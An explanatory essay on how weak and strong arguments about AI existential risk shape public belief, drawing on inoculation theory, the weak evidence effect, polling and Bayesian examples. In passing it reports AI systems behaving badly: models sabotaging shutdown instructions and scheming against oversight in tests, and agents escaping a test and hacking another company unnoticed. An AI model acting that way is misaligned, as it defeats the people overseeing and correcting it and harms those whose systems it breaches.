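# Weak and Strong Arguments About AI Risk and Their Effects on Public Acceptance

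## What counts as a weak argument, and how its effects could be measured

Some researchers, company leaders and campaigners believe that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone or leave people permanently unable to control their own future. They call this an existential risk, but disagree about how to introduce it to people who have never thought about it. Some expect a simple or softened argument to make listeners more receptive to a better one later. Others expect a poor first argument to do lasting damage, because people who reject it may also dismiss a better one (psychologists call the general effect inoculation). The dispute is hard to settle partly because "weak" has at least three meanings here and "persuaded" has four.

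### The case for existential risk

Versions of the case differ in detail, but most of them go through something like these six premises:

1. Companies will build AI systems that outperform people at most work that matters, including research, strategy and persuasion.
2. Some of these systems will act as agents, pursuing goals over long periods with little supervision.
3. Developers have no reliable way to choose those goals. Training rewards behaviour that looks right, and a system can learn to produce that behaviour while aiming at something else.
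4. Resources and continued operation are useful for almost any goal, so a system with the wrong goals will tend to seek power and resist shutdown.
5. Sufficiently capable systems could defeat human attempts to stop them.
6. Companies and governments are racing each other, and will deploy such systems before anyone has solved the problem in premise 3.

If all six hold, there is a serious chance that people lose control for good, or die.

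People dispute every step. Against premise 3, critics note that current models learn a great deal about human motives from human writing, and that companies train them to be helpful assistants. Defenders reply that a system can understand what people want without wanting it too. There is now some direct evidence for premise 4. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) cites controlled tests in which leading models sabotaged shutdown instructions and schemed against oversight. Those were test settings, and premise 5 needs much more evidence than that.

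The length of the chain affects how persuasive it is. Suppose a listener gives each of the six premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold. The whole chain then has a probability of 0.8⁶, or about 26%. At 90% per premise, it is 53%. If the listener gives five premises 80% but the other only 20%, the total drops to about 7%. These figures cover only one route to disaster, so they are not the listener's whole estimate of the danger. People could also use AI to build weapons, for example. Any thirty-second version has to leave premises out, so most of the short arguments people hear have gaps.

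### Three meanings of "weak"

An incident from the summer of 2026 helps separate the meanings. OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, and that neither company knew at first, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. A speaker could use that story in four ways.

| | Premises support the conclusion | Premises do not support the conclusion |
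|---|---|---|
| **Mild claim** | Agents broke into a company and nobody noticed at first, so firms that run such agents should expect more break-ins. | Agents broke into a company, so office workers will soon lose their jobs. |
| **Extreme claim** | The break-in is evidence that agents can get past their limits unnoticed. Here is the evidence for the other premises, and here is how likely extinction looks if they hold. | An AI has already escaped, so the machines will kill us all. |

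The columns differ in *argument strength*, which is how well the premises support the conclusion. The rows differ in *claim severity*, which is how bad the predicted harm is. A speaker can argue carefully or carelessly about either break-ins or extinction.

The third meaning concerns the *policy demand*, or what the speaker asks for. Any of the four arguments could end with a call for companies to report such incidents, for a government review before release, or for a ban on more powerful systems. Changing the demand changes the response a great deal, even when the argument stays the same. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely US voters to choose between pairs of policies. Support for a ban on systems more powerful than today's depended on the alternative offered. The ban won 63% to 17% against no regulation, but lost 21% to 66% against mandatory safety standards.

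In real campaigns, the severity of the claim, the strength of the argument and the demand tend to change together, which makes their effects easy to confuse. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) contrasts extinction messages with messages about lost jobs, unstable relationships and mental health. The second kind makes less severe claims, but its arguments are not necessarily weaker. A well-evidenced warning about jobs may be much better reasoned than a slogan about extinction. If one message beats the other in a test, the difference can be attributed to severity only if the researchers also matched the reasoning and the demand.

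Argument strength is also the hardest of the three to pin down, since someone has to judge it. Researchers can ask informed assessors whether the conclusion follows, or they can pretest the arguments on a separate group of ordinary people and use the ratings. Katja Grace (2024) did something similar in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, polling the American public on the ten arguments collected by the research group AI Impacts. The two methods can disagree, because informed assessors would rate a fallacy as weak even if most people found it convincing. A study that relies on pretest ratings alone is also nearly circular, since it defines strong arguments as those people find persuasive and then tests whether they persuade.

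### Four kinds of acceptance

Accepting an argument about AI risk can mean believing that the risk is real, worrying about it, supporting a policy, or taking action. Researchers who study AI opinion often measure one of these and write as if they had measured all four.

How likely people think a risk is can differ from how much they worry about it. In an older survey about nine possible causes of human extinction, YouGov found that the causes ranked somewhat differently by likelihood than by concern. One reason may be that worry seems pointless when a person can do nothing. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press that job losses were his main concern. He also brought up the film *Terminator* and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

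Researchers who measure worry also need to specify what the worry is about. In the older YouGov survey, 63% of people who often used AI tools were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, against 37% of people who never used them. In a 2026 Chapman University survey, heavy users worried less, as David Brancaccio reported in Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most*. But the Chapman researchers asked about AI harming politics, the economy, work and relationships, so both results may be right.

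The gap between belief and policy support is large enough to measure. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reported a Politico poll from September 2026 in which about two thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. In the same poll, 48% wanted to pause development. Even if everyone who wanted a pause also saw such a chance, at least one adult in seven saw one and did not back a pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026) offers a possible reason. Most respondents to the CBS poll worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but most also thought that the US had to develop AI faster than China, and very few wanted to stop it completely.

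People can also support a policy without sharing the concern behind it. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of adults were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, while 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. At least 13% therefore supported the standards without sharing the concern, so campaigners may be able to win votes for standards without convincing people that AI could cause extinction.

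Action is the least studied of the four. It includes writing to a lawmaker, giving money, joining a protest or changing a vote, all of which take more commitment than answering a survey question. Trippenbach and colleagues write that communication about existential risk has not produced sustained mobilisation. If they are right, very few people may be acting despite the high polling numbers.

### What different studies can show

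The simplest design is a before-and-after survey, in which the same people answer a question, read something and answer again. In a pilot study by Wilson, people spent about three minutes on an explainer about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). Afterwards 52% had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% had become more supportive of federal regulation. These results are weak evidence of the explainer's effect, because readers can guess which answer the researcher hopes for, and being asked twice can itself make people reconsider. There was also no comparison group that read about a different topic, so we can't tell how far opinions would have moved without the explainer.

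Polls repeated over several years have the same problem on a bigger scale. According to Pew Research Center (2026), the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, but too much else happened in those months to attribute the rise to any argument. The average can also hide differences between groups. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while concern among conservatives went from 45% to 44% over the same three years of warnings.

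A randomised comparison deals with this. Researchers randomly assign people to read either the argument or an unrelated text, then ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in politics, age and everything else, so if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the difference comes from the text.

The questions have to be identical, because differences in wording can affect answers more than an argument does. In a survey from around March 2026, YouGov found 41% of Americans concerned that "a technology" *will* cause the end of the human race. Six months later, Quinnipiac University asked whether future AI systems *could potentially threaten* human survival, and got 73%. Some of that gap may be a real change in opinion, but much of it is probably due to the wording. Respondents also need a "not sure" option. Eileen Yam, a Pew researcher,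 told 80,000 Hours that about a fifth of the public choose it on some AI questions.

Advocates' dispute about weak arguments is over how a first message affects people's response to a second. Even a good randomised comparison of two messages cannot settle this, because each participant reads only one. Testing it requires an *order experiment*, in which researchers randomly assign what people see first and then measure how they respond to the same later message.

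### The experiment that would answer the question

No published study seems to have done this with a weak and then a strong argument for AI risk. It would not be complicated. Researchers would divide people at random into three groups:

- The first group reads a weak argument for existential risk.
- The second reads a strong argument for the same conclusion.
- The third reads an unrelated text of the same length.

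A week or two later, everybody would read the same strong argument and answer questions on all four kinds of acceptance. In one answer, they would give their *p(doom)*, the probability that advanced AI causes human extinction or severe disempowerment.

The main comparison is between people who began with the weak argument and people who began with the unrelated text. Starting with the weak argument helped if that group ends up higher, and did harm if it ends up lower. Including a strong-argument group makes it possible to separate the effect of the argument's weakness from the effect of hearing any argument.

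Researchers would need to compare people's final views as well as how far the second text moves them. If the weak argument has already moved someone from 10% to 20%, the strong one may move them less, yet they may still finish higher than someone who never read the weak one. The weak and strong versions should also make the same claim and the same demand, so that only the reasoning differs. Testing a milder claim or a smaller demand would require extra groups.

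A subtler problem is that researchers pay participants to read the second text, while people outside a study can ignore the next argument if they find the first one silly. If researchers analyze only the participants who returned and read the second text, they could miss the most important way a bad argument does harm, which is by putting people off later arguments. They should record who drops out of each group, and perhaps make the second text optional for some participants.

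The sample would have to be large. A standard rule of thumb is:

n per group = 16 × variance ÷ (difference)²

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which describes how widely answers spread, and the difference is the smallest effect worth detecting. The 16 reflects two conventions: a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect, and an 80% chance of catching the effect if it exists. (More exactly it is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or 15.7.)

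Suppose the researchers want to detect a difference of 3 percentage points in answers on p(doom), and the answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. That standard deviation is a plausible guess for a question that draws replies from zero to near certainty. The variance is then 625, and 16 × 625 / 9 gives about 1,111 people per group, or 3,333 across three groups. If a fifth of participants drop out or answer "not sure", the researchers have to recruit about 4,170.

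Small effects take large samples to detect. A 5-point difference needs 400 people per group, but a 1.5-point difference needs 4,444. For comparison, the Reuters/Ipsos poll in The Straits Times had 1,277 respondents. Split into three groups, a sample of that size could reliably detect a difference of about 5 points but would often miss anything smaller, so advocates would learn little from a null result. Asking people for their p(doom) at the start as well as the end would roughly halve the number of people needed, if the two answers correlate at 0.7 and the analysis adjusts for the first.

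### How many people are still hearing it for the first time

The group that reads the unrelated text represents people who have not already encountered arguments about AI risk when they read the strong one. By late 2026 such people were becoming scarce in the United States. In the October AP-NORC poll carried by the Los Angeles Times, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In September, Quinnipiac University found that 73% were concerned about human survival, and just over half of that group were very concerned. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

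People can have this concern without knowing the argument, and many Americans have probably heard its conclusion but not its premises. When Quinnipiac University asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents, the subject of the six premises. In an earlier poll, from March, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that only 14% felt they knew a great deal about AI, while 53% said they knew "just some" or "hardly anything".

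Still, 69% of respondents to the Reuters/Ipsos poll had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. An order experiment on the general public now would mostly measure how one more argument affects people who have already heard several of unknown quality. To study newcomers, researchers would have to screen for them. Even if the other 31% all qualified, filling three groups of 1,111 would require screening nearly 11,000 adults, and people who missed that much news may not respond to arguments the way everyone else does.

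## How inoculation works, and whether it applies to AI risk

A vaccine exposes the body to a weakened virus so that it can fight off the real one later. In the early 1960s William McGuire, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, argued that beliefs can be protected in much the same way. Someone who has already met a weakened attack on a belief should hold on to it better when a strong attack comes. Advocates who fear weak arguments for AI risk have borrowed this idea, usually without the experiments behind it. The results of those experiments have mostly held up, but they tested something different from what the advocates worry about.

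### The theory

McGuire started with beliefs that almost nobody questions, which he called cultural truisms. One example is that people should brush their teeth after every meal. The process has five steps:

1. A person holds the belief and has rarely heard anyone attack it. McGuire thought people mostly avoid opposing arguments, which leaves them confident but out of practice.
2. They meet a weakened attack. Usually this means that someone mentions an argument against the belief and then refutes it.
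3. They notice that the belief is open to attack. Researchers call this *threat*.
4. The threat motivates them to learn the refutation and to look for more reasons of their own.
5. When a strong attack comes, they have answers ready and change their minds less.

In step 2, "weakened" means refuted. McGuire's experiments used plausible opposing arguments, such as the claim that yearly check-ups for everybody would swamp medical facilities. He refuted these arguments, then used the same ones, developed in detail, as the strong attack. He didn't test badly reasoned arguments that were left unrefuted.

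### The toothbrushing experiments

McGuire and his colleague Demetrios Papageorgis published the first test in 1961. They prepared students for an attack on several health truisms with either a *supportive defence*, which gave reasons for the belief, or a *refutational defence*, which raised arguments against it and refuted them. A few days later the students read a strong attack, and their beliefs held up best after the refutational defence.

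The original article contains too few statistics to calculate an exact effect size. A conservative estimate in *Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) works out at about 0.9 standard deviations compared with no preparation and 0.7 compared with the supportive defence. Those are large effects for a short exercise.

*The Effects of Type of Communication Issue and Initial Opinion Strength* (Foster, 1968) reports that about half of the students who had to write their own defence without an outline produced one argument or none. That fits McGuire's idea that people never practise defending a truism. Foster was less sure that people had never thought about the other side. When she asked psychology undergraduates to argue *against* truisms, they averaged between two and three arguments for each, about as many as they wrote against more disputed statements.

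*The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (McGuire, 1961) describes a companion experiment for which belief scores are available. McGuire told 168 students that they were helping to develop a test of analytic thinking. They read passages of about 600 words on four truisms: toothbrushing, yearly check-ups, yearly chest X-rays and the benefits of penicillin. To disguise the purpose, he had them underline the key clause in each paragraph. Some attacks on the truisms repeated arguments that the student had just seen refuted, and others used new ones. Students later rated their beliefs on a scale from 1 to 15.

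| Read before the attack | Belief with no attack | After an attack using the refuted arguments | After an attack using new arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.44 | – | 9.94 |
| Supportive defence | 13.48 | – | 10.54 |
| Refutational defence | 11.30 | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both defences | 12.62 | 11.51 | 11.25 |

An attack lowered belief by 2.5 points among students who had no preparation. The supportive defence produced the highest scores before an attack but did not reliably protect students against one. The refutational defence protected them almost completely, but only against the arguments it covered. Students who read both defences resisted new arguments nearly as well as those already covered.

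Earlier experiments by McGuire and Papageorgis had also found protection against new arguments. Those experiments left two days or a week between the defence and the attack, whereas this one took place in a single two-hour session. McGuire suggested that people need time to find their own reasons, and that their motivation to look for them eventually fades.

Reading the defence after the attack restored belief about as well as reading it beforehand had protected it. He had also expected the order to matter, and the short session may again be why it didn't.

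Fransen and colleagues repeated the first experiment with 679 students at Dutch universities. They used an old truism about the benefits of antibiotics and a new one about the importance of investing in education. The attack came two to seven days after the defence. It lowered belief by 2.22 points among students with no preparation, 2.40 after the supportive defence and 1.40 after the refutational defence.

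The benefit looks smaller if we compare final scores. After the attack, students who had read the refutational defence averaged 11.51 and unprepared students 10.91, a difference of 0.6 on a 15-point scale. This is partly because the first group started slightly lower, at 12.91 against 13.13. That gap could be due to chance, but McGuire's students showed a larger one in the same direction, so even a refuted argument may weaken a belief slightly. On antibiotics alone, the refutational defence did not reliably do better than no preparation.

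In the replication, Fransen and colleagues excluded 188 students who scored below 10 on either belief after the first text, because they wanted to study people who held both beliefs firmly. Some of those students may have scored low because the weakened attack had convinced them. Excluding them matters little for the original theory, but a study of whether weak arguments for AI risk help or hurt would need to include such people.

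### Later tests, including the failures

In 2010 John Banas and Stephen Rains pooled 54 tests of inoculation in a meta-analysis. The average benefit over no preparation was about 0.42 standard deviations (converted from figures quoted by Fransen and colleagues), so a typical inoculated person resisted the attack better than about 66% of unprepared people. The advantage over a supportive message was smaller, about 0.22 standard deviations, and only half of the studies made that comparison.

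Banas and Rains also looked for conditions that make inoculation stronger or weaker, but mostly didn't find them. On average, inoculation worked as well against new arguments as against refuted ones, unlike in McGuire's single-session experiment. Resistance did not follow the rise and fall over time that McGuire had suggested. Neither more involvement with the topic nor more threat made a reliable difference. The threat result is a problem for the theory, since threat is supposed to trigger steps 4 and 5.

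Researchers have since used inoculation in politics, health and commerce, according to the review article *Inoculation theory* (2024). Much of the recent work concerns misinformation, where the method is often called *prebunking*, which means refuting a false claim before people meet it. Some prebunking corrects a particular claim, while some teaches people to spot a trick, such as presenting unqualified people as experts.

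*Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017) tested a warning about fake experts on climate change. The warning reduced the influence of misinformation among strong supporters of free markets. When Schmid-Petri and Bürger repeated the experiment in Germany, they found only a small effect, in a subset of free-market supporters. They suggested that Germans were less divided over climate change, so that many participants already held accurate beliefs and had little room to improve.

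In *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources*, Chun, Durbin and colleagues ran a much larger version with 3,007 US adults in May 2023. Half read a warning about fake experts, with examples from the tobacco industry, and the other half read about Delta Airlines. Everyone then judged headlines about climate change and genetically modified food, and read a misleading article about one of those topics.

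The warning changed which headlines people picked. On climate, the share choosing a headline with real experts rose from 63.6% to 73.4%. Nearly all the improvement came from people avoiding the bad headlines, and they were generally no more drawn to the good ones. But the misleading articles still made people's beliefs less accurate, and the warning did not measurably reduce this effect.

The warning may still have protected beliefs. The climate article lowered accuracy by 0.087 on a four-point scale, and the warning seemed to restore 0.033 of that, with a margin of error of about 0.063 either way. The true effect could be anywhere from slightly harmful to large enough to undo all the damage. When an attack changes beliefs this little, even 3,000 participants are too few to show whether inoculation blocks it.

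### How the idea reached people worried about AI

The rationalist community, an online movement that has long worried about AI, picked up the idea from *The Cowpox of Doubt*, a 2014 Slate Star Codex post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. He argues that people who enjoy debunking homeopathy and moon-landing hoaxes come to think false beliefs are always obvious, and so get worse at doubting their own. The post doesn't discuss AI.

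Alexander explains the mechanism with the example of a religious person who hears that Jesus is just a copy of the warrior god Mithras. The believer opens a history book, finds that this is untrue, and becomes more sceptical of the next argument against Christianity.

Alexander gives no data, and his example differs from McGuire's experiments in two ways. The believer has to look up the refutation himself instead of being given one, and he mainly learns that atheists say silly things and aren't worth listening to. That judgment about the speakers could put him off every later argument they make, including those unrelated to Mithras. McGuire's students were reading passages for what they thought was an analytic test, with no advocate to dismiss, so his results can't show how often this happens.

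A later post on the forum LessWrong, *Idea Inoculation + Inferential Distance*, applied inoculation to bad explanations. The post is no longer on the site, so this account of its argument relies on readers' comments. According to one commenter who agreed with it, a listener who gets a quick or poor explanation of a complex idea remembers a distorted version. When the idea comes up again, they mistake it for that version and dismiss it. Another commenter described a different problem, in which a student who first gets a smaller version of an idea feels that they have "got it" and loses interest in the full one.

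*Inferential distance* is the gap between what a listener already accepts and what they would have to accept before a claim makes sense to them. It is short between people who share a lot of background. The post seems to have stressed growing up in the same town and going to the same schools, and some commenters objected that having studied a technical subject matters far more.

Most people lack the background to follow the case for existential risk. One premise, for example, is that developers have no reliable way to choose an AI system's goals. A machine-learning engineer already knows that training rewards certain outputs and doesn't install a goal directly. Someone who imagines programmers typing in the goals line by line needs to hear about training first. If they hear only the conclusion, they may assume the reasoning behind it resembles the plot of a film, and reject that instead of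 the actual argument.

One commenter pointed out that people often warm to things simply because they have come across them before, so a poor first explanation might instead make the idea more acceptable. The comments contain no evidence about whether this effect or inoculation is stronger for complex ideas.

### When a weak argument for AI risk could inoculate people

Classic inoculation protects a belief that the listener already has, so whether it applies depends on what the listener believes. For someone who is sure that AI is harmless, a weak argument that AI could cause human extinction is an attack on that belief. If someone refutes the argument, McGuire's theory applies fairly directly.

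But most Americans are already concerned about human survival, as the Quinnipiac poll found, so a weak argument for AI risk supports what they already believe. The nearest equivalent in McGuire's experiment is the supportive defence, which produced high belief scores at first but hardly protected the belief when it was attacked. If AI risk works the same way, weak arguments could leave advocates with a large worried public that changes its mind as soon as it reads a good rebuttal. People who warn about inoculation rarely mention this danger, although it now applies to more of the audience than inoculation does. McGuire's supportive passages were properly developed, however, so a poor argument may not strengthen belief much even at first.

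Inoculation may affect even people with no settled view, although in the original theory they have nothing to protect. In a 2007 experiment on agricultural biotechnology, Michelle Wood gave all the inoculated participants the same message, which raised possible objections and refuted them. They became more resistant to later attacks whether they had started out in favour, neutral or opposed. The experiment did not test inoculation without refutation.

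McGuire doubted that all his findings would extend beyond truisms. He expected people who know that a belief is controversial to make better use of supportive arguments, and perhaps to avoid refutational ones because they are unpleasant reminders of the other side. "AI will not kill everyone" may have been close to a truism once, but it clearly isn't now. Even the original truisms no longer qualify. When Fransen and colleagues tried them on students in a pilot, none reached the required average of 13 out of 15.

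The lack of a refutation is a bigger problem for the analogy. People usually come across weak arguments for AI risk in a video clip, a post or a conversation, and often nobody there rebuts them. In McGuire's terms, an argument without a refutation is an attack, and his attacks persuaded people. His attacks were also well made, so a sloppy argument would probably persuade fewer people. But the theory predicts that a sloppy argument would make people more resistant only if they spot the flaw and answer it themselves, like the believer in the Slate Star Codex example.

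Hearing a weak argument refuted may not protect people against a better one. To someone who has heard a refutation of the claim that AI will come to hate humans, an argument about what training does and doesn't control is still new. In McGuire's single session, refutation alone did nothing against new arguments. The evidence for inoculation is more favourable when more time passes between the refutation and the new argument, and protection can extend to other topics. Parker, Ivanov and Compton found in 2012 that inoculation messages about unprotected sex also protected negative attitudes toward binge drinking.

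Protection could also spread through the rounding-off that LessWrong readers described. A listener who mistakes the argument about training for the one about hatred will apply the old refutation to it, even though it doesn't fit. This seems quite likely to happen, since the two arguments have the same conclusion and often come from the same people, but no study of AI risk appears to have tested whether it does.

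The inoculation analogy works best when a critic rebuts a weak argument in public. For example, an advocate might post that an AI has already escaped, so the machines will kill us all. A well-known critic might reply that some agents broke into one company's systems, but that the advocate has skipped every step between that and extinction. The critic might add that readers should expect more posts like it. Readers who already found the fear silly would then have received the threat, refutation and forewarning that make up a full inoculation. They may also repeat the reply to their friends.

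A month later they come across a careful argument that uses the same break-in as evidence for one of its premises. They recognise the break-in, remember the critic's reply and stop reading. Having resisted, they may also feel surer of their view. McGuire found the strongest protection in cases like this, where the later attack reuses material that someone has already refuted. Readers who missed the reply, or who were already worried, might not react this way.

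If inoculation changed beliefs about AI risk as much as it does in the average inoculation study, by 0.42 standard deviations, researchers could detect the effect with only about 91 people per group. With the same spread of p(doom) answers as before, the difference would be 10.5 points. The order experiment proposed earlier would be much larger, so if it found nothing, advocates could at least rule out an effect of this size.

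### Inoculating people against false claims about superintelligence

In *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute proposed using inoculation deliberately, by warning people about false claims before they meet them and explaining why the claims are wrong. For example, a communicator might warn people that they will hear that no serious scientist worries about losing control of AI, and then name several who do. Baum drew heavily on research about climate misinformation. Advocates who talk about inoculation usually fear instead that it will make people resist good arguments about AI.

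That example is easy because the claim is plainly false, which isn't so in many disputes about superintelligence. People who prebunk climate misinformation can point to a scientific consensus, but AI researchers have no comparable consensus on extinction, so refuting a claim often requires arguing the whole case. Anyone can also use the method, including a company that wants to avoid regulation. It could quote the silliest argument for extinction risk it could find, refute it, and warn voters to expect more of the same.

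Warnings can also make people trust good evidence less. In the experiment by Chun and colleagues, one of the accurate headlines was about 90 Nobel laureates who said that genetically modified food was safe. People who had read the warning about fake experts were slightly less likely to click on it and to believe it, by 0.07 and 0.05 points on four-point scales. These drops were small and this was one headline out of eight, so they may be due to chance. Chun and colleagues suspect that readers mistook the laureates for fake experts. Campaigners on AI risk rely heavily on open letters signed by famous scientists, including Nobel laureates, and a warning about fake experts could easily make the public trust those letters less.

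## What listeners infer when the argument they hear is weak

Inoculation usually requires someone to rebut the weak argument, but a weak argument can also lower belief by itself. In several experiments, people who heard one mildly good reason to expect something thought it less likely than people who heard no reason. Psychologists disagree about why. The answer matters to advocates because it affects whether a better argument could restore belief.

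### The weak evidence effect

About a month before the 2010 US midterm elections, Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman, psychologists at Brown University, asked 98 people how likely the Republicans were to win the House of Representatives. Some participants read only that the elections were coming up. The others also read that Colorado's largest newspaper had endorsed Ryan Frazier, a Republican in a close race there (Scharfenberg, 2011, *The "Weak Evidence Effect"*).

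*Is Weak Evidence Better Than No Evidence?* (NHPR, 2013) reports that participants who read about an endorsement favoring the Republicans rated a Republican win at 56.3 out of 100, compared with 64.8 among those who didn't read about it. A separate group had judged the endorsement to be slightly good news for the party.

Participants then chose between $10 for certain and $30 if the Republicans won. Those who had read about the endorsement were less likely to gamble. Based on each group's average estimate of the Republicans' chances, the gamble was worth about $17 to those who had read about the endorsement and $19 to the rest, more than the certain $10 in both cases.

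The same thing happened with other topics. Brown University (2011) reports that people thought it less likely that a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025 if they had just read about a bill offering buyers a $250 tax credit. *Perceiving Speaker's Certainty* (Fang and Li, 2025) quotes a similar question about Afghanistan, where news of 9,000 extra European troops made a stable government seem less likely.

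Fernbach and his colleagues think that people focus on the reason they are given and forget the others. Someone who is given no reason thinks of their own, such as petrol prices or better batteries. Someone who reads about the tax credit considers only whether $250 would change what people buy, and decides it wouldn't.

Something similar could happen with AI. A person asked whether AI could cause a catastrophe might think of engineered viruses, attacks on power grids or systems that nobody can switch off. If an advocate mentions only that chatbots might come to hate us, the listener may judge the whole danger by that argument. The effect could be strongest among people who are already worried, since their own reasons may be better than the advocate's. Sloman also pointed out that critics could exploit the effect by drawing attention to the other side's weakest argument. He and Fernbach didn't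 think the effect was inevitable, because people such as jurors and investors often weigh several pieces of evidence.

### Faint praise

Another explanation is that listeners consider why the speaker chose a weak argument. Commenters on *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, a LessWrong post about the Brown experiments, raised this possibility. People who want to convince others normally use their best evidence, so if that evidence is weak, they probably have nothing better. On this view, it can be rational for listeners to lower their belief in the claim.

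Harris, Corner and Hahn (2013), in *James is polite and punctual (and useless)*, call this an inference from critical missing evidence. They had tested the idea earlier, in *Damned by Faint Praise* (2009), on 95 Cardiff University undergraduates. The students rated from 0 to 100 whether a fictional applicant, James, should get a place to study mathematics. They then read a reference saying that he was punctual and always did his best to look smart, and rated him again.

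When the reference came from the teacher who had taught James maths throughout his A-levels, his rating fell. When it came from a tutor who saw him once a term, it did not reliably change. A maths teacher would know whether James was any good at maths and would presumably mention it if he were. In symbols, the effect should appear when

P(no mention of ability | able) < P(no mention of ability | not able)

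For a tutor who knows nothing about his maths, the two probabilities are about equal, so the silence tells us little.

Some of the students read the teacher's account of how clever James was before they read that he was punctual. For them, the remark about punctuality raised his rating, because the important information was no longer missing.

The difference between teacher and tutor was close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, and only on a one-tailed test, so the experiment is modest evidence that expertise matters. The students' own estimates of what each referee would mention gave some further support, because they correlated with the final ratings (at 0.43), as Bayes' rule predicts.

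The Brown researchers report in their abstract that the second of their five experiments ruled out this explanation, that people were inferring the absence of stronger evidence. There may be no real conflict, because the sentence about the tax credit had no identified source, whereas a reference is written by someone who wants to help the applicant. Arguments about AI risk are probably more like the reference, since they usually come from people with a view to promote.

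### Who expects the strongest argument first

*A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) tested the speaker explanation with a game. Two contestants can see five sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, that are hidden from a judge. One contestant wins if the judge decides that the average length is above 5 inches, and the other wins if the judge decides it is below. Each contestant may show the judge one stick.

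Suppose the contestant arguing for "longer" shows a 6-inch stick. On its own, the stick slightly favours that side. But if it is the longest of the five, the other four must average more than 4.75 inches, with none longer than 6, for that side to be right, which is unlikely.

The researchers analysed answers from 723 people in the US, the UK and Canada. Participants first said which stick they expected each contestant to show, then acted as the judge. About two thirds expected contestants to show their strongest stick first. In this group, weak evidence for a contestant's claim lowered average belief in it to 34.7, where 50 was neutral. Among the other third, the average was 50.1.

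The difference is large, but the researchers did not randomly assign people's expectations. People who expected weaker sticks might have been paying less attention, which could also have kept their answers near 50. Barnett and colleagues used attention checks and asked people to explain their choices, and many gave thoughtful explanations. Some participants may have assumed that a clever contestant would hold back the best stick to seem less biased.

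Advocates for AI safety who believe that AI could kill everyone sometimes talk about job losses instead, because that sounds more reasonable. A listener who doesn't know this may conclude that job losses are the worst outcome they expect. Nate Soares, who argues for speaking bluntly about extinction, thinks audiences take their cue from how seriously the speaker treats the danger.

People also draw conclusions from silence. In *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (Young, Madsen and Yousefi, 2023), 325 British participants read about politicians who ignored a question about a tax reform. When the politician would have liked to say that the reform had worked, silence made participants doubt that it had. The effect was larger for the finance minister than for a junior member of parliament. It was also larger in parliament, where participants knew that lying was illegal.

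When politicians ignored a question about whether the policy had failed, people also became more confident that it had. An AI executive who dodges a question about extinction could therefore increase concern about it, and a weak reassurance might do the same.

### A worked example

Imagine that a listener puts the chance of an existential danger from AI at 30%. An advocate who seems well informed gives her a weak argument. She thinks that if the danger were real, such a person would have only a weak argument 30% of the time. If it weren't, that would happen 80% of the time. Bayes' rule gives

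P(danger | weak argument) = (0.30 × 0.3) ÷ (0.30 × 0.3 + 0.70 × 0.8) = 0.09 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 0.14

Her belief has more than halved, although nothing the advocate said counts against the danger.

How far the listener's belief in the danger falls depends on how much she thinks the advocate knows. Suppose uninformed people have only a weak argument 80% of the time, whether or not the danger is real. If she is sure the advocate is uninformed, her probability that the danger is real stays at 0.30. If she thinks the advocate is equally likely to be informed or uninformed, it drops to 0.23.

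What listeners infer also depends on how easy it would be to find better evidence. In the mathematical model in *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022), weak evidence can lower a fully rational observer's belief even when the only bias is selective reporting of results. If a stronger test would have been easy, someone has probably tried it and had no success to report.

Nobody can run a test of human extinction, so the lack of conclusive proof is only weak evidence against the danger. If informed advocates would lack a strong argument 70% of the time even when the danger is real, hearing a weak one lowers the listener's belief only to 0.27. Researchers can test whether current models resist being shut down, however, so listeners have more reason to doubt an advocate who claims that they do but cites no tests.

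A week later, someone else gives her a strong argument. She thinks an informed advocate would have one this good 70% of the time if the danger is real and 20% of the time if it isn't. Her final estimate of the probability that the danger is real depends on how she treats the earlier discount.

| What the listener does | Before the strong argument | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Never hears the weak argument | 0.30 | 0.60 |
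| Hears both, and decides the first speaker missed the better argument | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Hears both, and keeps the discount | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Stops listening after the weak argument | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Her belief fell because she assumed that a well-informed person had no better argument to give. Once she hears a better one, that assumption looks wrong. If she realises that the first speaker had missed it, she can go back to 0.30 and update from there to 0.60.

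Listeners can reasonably keep the discount if the two speakers looked at separate bodies of evidence, since the first speaker's failure to find much is still some evidence against the claim. But they may also keep it because they remember that the idea seemed silly and have forgotten why.

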